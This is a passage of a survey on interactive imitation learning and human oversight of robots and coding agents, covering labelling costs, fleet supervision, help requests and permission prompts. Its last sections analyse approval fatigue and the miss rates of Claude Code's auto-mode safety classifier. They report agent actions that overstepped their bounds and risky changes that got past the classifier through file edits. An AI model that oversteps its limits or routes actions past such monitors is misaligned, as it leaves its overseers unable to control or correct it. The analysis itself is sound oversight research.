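*R* is the largest possible total reward, and *u* is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. If *R* is 100 and *u* is 1, interaction has the advantage as long as its labels cost well under 100 times as much as recorded ones. If *u* is 50, its labels have to cost well under twice as much.

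Li and Zhang tested this in four simulated movement tasks, with trained policies as the experts. STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels in several tasks, although it gained less in the easier ones. They also propose WARM-STAGGER, which first rules out any policy that disagrees with a set of demonstrations and then requests expert labels for single states. They prove that it does not do much worse than either source of data alone, and in some tests it did better than both. HG-DAgger also starts from demonstrations, using 10,000 steps of them.

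Li and Zhang's measure of labelling effort does not describe a takeover well because, as they acknowledge, a person who has taken control can supply a short run of corrections with less effort than labelling the same states one at a time. STAGGER's episodes in these tasks could also last 1,000 steps, so a single label may require hundreds of environment steps.

The table below uses invented figures to show how much the unit matters. It assumes that all four methods produce equally good policies and that the robot takes ten steps a second, or 600 a minute. Attention includes all the time a person spends watching, labelling, controlling the robot or moving between tasks.

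| Method | Labels | Minutes of control | Minutes of watching | Total minutes of attention | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra demonstrations | 36,000 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 36,000 |
| Labelling single states | 600 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60,000 |
| Human-gated | 9,000 | 15 | 65 | 80 | 48,000 |
| Agent-gated | 12,000 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 90,000 |

Labelling single states requires the fewest labels but the most attention, because the person studies each of the 600 states for ten seconds. The human-gated method requires a quarter of the control time that demonstrations do, but a third more attention. The agent-gated method requires the least attention, even with ten minutes added for responding to calls, but the most robot time. Demonstrations take the fewest environment steps.

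Which method is cheaper depends on the relative price of robot time and a person's time. If a robot minute costs *r* times as much as a person's minute, demonstrations cost 60 + 60*r* and the agent-gated method costs 30 + 150*r*, so the agent-gated method is cheaper only if *r* is below one third. The value of *r* may be close to zero for a simulator, but it could easily be above one for a surgical robot or a test car that needs a safety driver.

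*AutoIntervene*'s 74% saving is in the time the operator spends in control. Its learners trained on takeovers from ten successful episodes, collected in two rounds of five, and the number of extra demonstrations was also ten. If the operator had to watch every episode, and each took as long as an extra demonstration, they would spend just as long paying attention, and longer once unsuccessful episodes were counted. The gate therefore saves the operator's time only if they can do something else until it alerts them.

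Methods that use equal numbers of labels can still differ in a similar way. In Cai and colleagues' MetaDrive comparison, AIM used about as many expert actions as behaviour cloning, but its learner took nearly four times as many steps in the simulator. Kelly and colleagues also matched the number of labels, so their comparison doesn't count the time HG-DAgger's expert spent watching the learner drive well.

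### Safety during training and after it

A policy trained by behaviour cloning can cause harm only after training, when it starts to act. A gated learner acts throughout training, when it is least competent, so the gate and the fallback have to prevent its mistakes from causing harm.

In EGPO's main experiment, the expert kept the crash cost close to zero during training, but the trained learner had a higher crash cost than the cloned policy. Dividing crash cost by success rate, to account for the cloned policy's unfinished drives, gives 0.66 per completed drive for EGPO and 0.23 for cloning. The cloned policy was therefore safer after training, although it was much slower and less useful.

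The trial with a human supervisor gave the opposite result. The cloned policy's crash cost was 0.99 per test drive and the EGPO learner's was 0.12, but EGPO's training had already added a total cost of 6.14. If recording the demonstrations caused no crashes, the difference of 0.87 per drive offsets EGPO's training cost after about seven drives. A policy that will make thousands of journeys can justify some risk in training if the crashes are minor or happen in a simulator, but not if they could kill someone.

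The relevant safety figure also depends on whether the gate stays in place after training. ThriftyDAgger's policy completed the ring task 73% of the time without help and every time with a person available. The lower figure applies if the robot will work alone, and the higher one applies only if a person will always be available to help. An engineer can also add a gate to a cloned policy after training, as Zhang and Cho did in their racing simulator.

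## One supervisor for many robots or software agents

A company with a hundred robots will not want to keep a hundred people on standby, so the robots have to share a smaller staff. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Fleet-DAgger* that companies including Amazon, Waymo and Zoox use remote staff to help robots that are stuck or at risk.

### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose 100 robots each need help five times an hour, for two minutes each time.

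- The fleet makes 100 × 5 = 500 requests an hour.
- Answering them takes 500 × 2 = 1,000 minutes.
- One person can give at most 60 minutes of help an hour, so the fleet needs 1,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7, or 17 people who are almost constantly busy.

Seventeen people would have so little spare time that any burst of requests would leave a long queue. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula, Erlang C, gives an average wait of about a minute with 18 people and 12 seconds with 20. With 20 people, about a third of requests wait, and those requests wait 36 seconds on average. The formula overstates the wait somewhat, because a waiting robot makes no new requests. But it also assumes that robots need help independently of one another, and robots that share a policy may fail together, for example when a supplier changes the packaging of a product they handle.

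A person also needs time to work out what the robot was doing. If this adds 30 seconds to each two-minute call, the fleet needs 21 people instead of 17.

With only ten people, 200 of the 500 requests would go unanswered every hour. A gate for a single robot weighs the benefits of a takeover against its drawbacks. When people are scarce, one drawback is that another robot goes without help, so the gate has to compare the robots and allocate help among them.

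The robot most likely to fail should not always get the supervisor's attention first. Suppose robot A has a 40% chance of a failure that counts as a loss of 10, and a person can prevent it in one minute. Robot B has a 5% chance of a failure that counts as a loss of 1,000, and preventing it takes five minutes. Helping A prevents an average loss of 4 per minute, while helping B prevents 10 per minute.

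### Fleet-DAgger

Fleet-DAgger allocates people by ranking the robots at every time step:

1. A program gives each robot a priority score.
2. A person who is already helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, and longer if its priority remains high.
3. Each free person goes to the highest-ranked robot that has no helper.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

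The minimum time, five steps in the simulations, limits the rapid switching that LazyDAgger was designed to reduce. In a test of other values, minimums of one step and of 20 steps or more gave a worse return on people's time than five steps did.

Hoque and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the robots, including their own, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk). C.U.R. gives top priority to robots that have already failed, because a walking robot that has fallen over, for example, does no work until a person resets it. It then ranks robots in unfamiliar states, judged by ensemble disagreement, followed by robots that a safety critic like Recovery RL's rates as likely to fail. For an initial period, though, the program ignores fallen robots and people spend their time controlling the others, because corrections improve the policy, and a robot reset with a poor policy will mostly fail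 again. All the robots share one policy and one pool of corrections, so helping one robot can improve the other 99.

The measure of success is the return on human effort:

return = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total time spent helping)

*Reward-DAgger* later used a simpler version that counts episodes with a takeover. The original is roughly the average reward per robot divided by the average helping time per person. Suppose 100 robots and ten people complete 800 tasks, with 400 units of helping time. The return is 0.1 × 800 ÷ 401, or about 0.2. Adding ten people who never help doubles the return to 0.4, because the average helping time per person halves. The measure is useful for comparing allocation rules with the same staff, but a poor guide to how many people to employ.

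In simulation, ten trained policies stood in for human supervisors, overseeing 100 robots for 10,000 time steps. C.U.R. completed the most tasks in all three environments, and its return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives.

Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps in which supervisors could reset failed robots but not control them. The table shows the number of successes across the fleet.

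| Allocation during training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube in a robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only, with extra demonstrations | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertainty, then failed robots | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The supervisor itself | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The C.U.R. ranking clearly helped the fleet get more work done during training, but its effect on the learned policy was mixed. With about the same amount of help, random allocation produced a better policy than C.U.R. on the cube task and one almost as good as C.U.R.'s on the two-legged walking task. Random help may have covered a wider variety of states.

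Adding supervisors brought diminishing returns. In the walking tasks, results were similar with 25 and 50 supervisors, while a single supervisor spent all its time resetting robots because they fell faster than it could pick them up. In the cube task, results were similar with any number of supervisors from five up.

In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms pushing blocks. C.U.R. again did best, but by a small margin. The margin may have been small partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the policy can be uncertain in states where it needs no help. The method assumes that every supervisor is equally skilled, understands each robot's situation immediately and can switch between robots without delay. These assumptions hold for the simulated supervisors but not for a person who has just finished helping another robot.

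### Fewer and better calls

A fleet can also shorten its queue by making fewer unnecessary calls. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, which extends Sirius to robots that do many different tasks. Its world model, a network that predicts how the camera view will change, generates several possible futures. Two predictors check these futures. One is a classifier trained on the moments before past interventions, so it detects the kinds of failure that people have stopped before. The other measures how far the predicted views are from familiar ones. After an alarm, a person watches the robot and decides whether to take over, so a false alarm may require only a short look.

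The novelty test becomes looser as a task needs less help. If the robots work by themselves 20% of the time, it flags views more unusual than about 86% of those in a validation set. If they work by themselves 80% of the time, the figure is about 94%. (The printed formula uses the share of human intervention, which would have the opposite effect, but the graph beside it uses the share of autonomous work.)

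This adjustment can reinforce itself. A looser test produces fewer calls, so people intervene less, which loosens the test again even if the policy has not improved. The formula limits this loosening by capping the figure at about 94.5%.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with only five operators, over three rounds on 12 simulated household tasks and ten real ones. People had to watch everything in the first round because the predictors had no interventions to learn from. With help available, the robots succeeded more than 95% of the time. Without help, the policy's success rate rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robot. On a task that involved placing a coffee mug, each predictor alone matched a human supervisor's judgement 85 to 87% of the time, and the two together matched it 99% of the time.

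In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a robot that detects a failure adds a request to a queue, and the next idle operator takes the oldest one. This is simple and prevents any robot from waiting forever, but an operator can help a robot that has stalled harmlessly before one that is about to drop something.

ARMADA's failure detector compares the robot's whole attempt so far with every demonstration and measures the mismatch with the closest one. Before an operator takes over, the robot can rewind to the last moment when the mismatch was at most a fifth of its current value, while a person puts the objects back. Without rewinding, an operator who took over after the robot had knocked over a cup of marbles would have nothing useful to demonstrate. Remote staff cannot do the whole job because someone must be in the room to reset the objects.

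Yu and colleagues report that the detector's balanced accuracy averages nearly 95% across four real tasks. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 94.5% for pouring marbles but only 80% for hanging a mug. If these scores came from the same runs, the average could not exceed 94%, even with perfect scores on the other two tasks.

These averages understate how much false alarms matter in a fleet. In that comparison, the detector interrupted about 18% of successful mug-hanging attempts and 9% of successful pouring attempts. If 100 robots each made 30 successful attempts an hour, these rates would produce about 530 and 260 unnecessary calls an hour. If each call took as long as in the opening example, the mug-hanging fleet would need more staff for false alarms alone than the fleet in that example needs for all its requests.

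After two more rounds of training, ARMADA's intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, which needs a person to watch constantly. Rewinding required extra help, so ARMADA started with a higher intervention rate and had more room to reduce it. Its success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the rise with Sirius. A version of ARMADA without rewinding improved less.

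Yu and colleagues also had three robots fold towels at the same time, each in a different setting. In each 20-minute session, the three robots collected more than twice as much correction data as a single robot, and the resulting policies performed better in a setting they had not seen. The comparison cannot separate the effect of more data from that of more varied settings. Three robots are also too few to show how the queue behaves when many robots request help at once.

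### What a robot does while it waits

A robot can wait for help if holding still does not make things worse. An arm that has missed a grasp can stop above the table for several minutes and lose only working time. In Fleet-DAgger's simulations, a robot that had fallen or dropped its cube stayed idle until it was reset. Liu and colleagues consider Sirius-Fleet best suited to tasks of this kind, in which objects move slowly and an operator can easily correct a mistake.

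Other robots can wait only for a limited time or in certain places. A drone can hover until its battery runs low. An arm holding a pan over a flame has to move the pan before stopping. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 240 metres during the 12-second average wait in the example with 20 staff, so a remote person cannot be its emergency driver. The car needs an onboard fallback that can bring it to a safe stop, and a person can then help it continue. Prioritising calls by urgency helps only if robots call early enough for the order to matter.

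### KnowNo

Language models introduced another reason for a robot to ask for help, which is that an instruction may have more than one reasonable meaning. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, is the origin of one line of work on agents that request help. It works like this:

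1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both exceed the threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl does, so the robot uses it without asking.

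The threshold comes from conformal calibration on 400 scenarios with known correct answers. For a target of 85% success, the threshold is low enough to keep the correct option in at least 85% of new scenarios of the same kind. For a task with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so one threshold covers the whole task.

The guarantee covers how often the robot and person succeed together but doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. A robot with a worse language model can meet the same target by asking more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

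Overall, KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with, but it still asked often. When a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of the 50 trials. It completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. One person could easily answer a single robot's questions at this rate but could not keep up with a large fleet.

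KnowNo also detects ambiguity rather than danger. If the only bowl on the counter is metal and the model is confident about using it, only one option remains, so the robot does not ask. The guarantee assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers faithfully, so it would not hold if the person always picked the first option.

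### Permission prompts in coding agents

A software agent can usually pause safely, so its designers can have it stop before every important action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this arrangement in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, it asked the user to approve each command or change to a file. The type of action triggers the request, so this gate doesn't need to estimate danger, but most requests concern harmless actions. Users then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

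According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this does not prove that users are careless. But someone who approved every prompt without reading it would give the same answer as current users 97% of the time, so they would rarely notice any benefit from reading.

Anthropic tested whether people would stop a dangerous command that appeared among ordinary prompts. The software vendor Hyrax reports that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% did so early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People also become less vigilant when they watch one machine for a long time, but in this test the system pointed out every action that needed a decision. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because more than four in five testers missed the command even early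 in a session. Testers may take less care than people working on their own files, and Anthropic ran the study while arguing for an automatic alternative.

Running several agents at once makes careful review harder. Suppose a developer has ten agents, each of which asks for approval 30 times an hour. Spending ten seconds reading each request would take 50 minutes of every hour, while clicking "approve" after two seconds would take 10 minutes. The agents get more work done if the developer approves requests without reading them, but the gate then stops almost nothing, even though the prompts still appear and the requests are recorded as approved by a person.

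People seem to give more thought to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are rarer than permission requests and easier to judge as a whole, so a person's attention may be more useful when reviewing them. However, users may reject many plans out of preference rather than because they are dangerous, and an agent can still run a harmful command after a person approves a sensible plan.

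As users gain experience, they also move from approving actions to interrupting them, in effect switching from an agent-gated scheme to a human-gated one. New Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share passes 40% by 750 sessions, while the share of turns users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%.

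Experienced users may interrupt more because they watch more closely, or because they set harder tasks on which the agent makes more mistakes. The study behind these figures, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also notes that some users may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences. An interruption works only if the person notices the problem in time, and a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

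Agents can also stop on their own, as KnowNo's robot does. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. That figure does not show whether the agent asks at the right moments.

### Classifiers that approve actions

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic's post *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the user eventually gets a prompt if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. It also warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intention is unclear or when the classifier has too little information about the system the agent is working on.

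The classifier's performance depends on the test. In Anthropic's study, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed the other 11%. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, it missed 17% of real actions in which the agent had gone further than it should, and it raised false alarms on 0.4% of ordinary actions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports these figures, along with Anthropic's advice that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

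Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that found a miss rate of 81%. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about running servers and releasing software, so the rate reflects the hardest cases rather than typical use. Many of the risky changes got through because the agent made them by editing files, which bypassed the classifier, so a more accurate classifier would not have caught them.

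In Anthropic's comparison, the classifier did much better than people who had to approve every action, but this does not show how well people would do if they saw only a few suspicious ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and the classifier has a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. It would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. A person could review those 48 carefully, but the one or two dangerous actions that the classifier missed would go ahead unreviewed.
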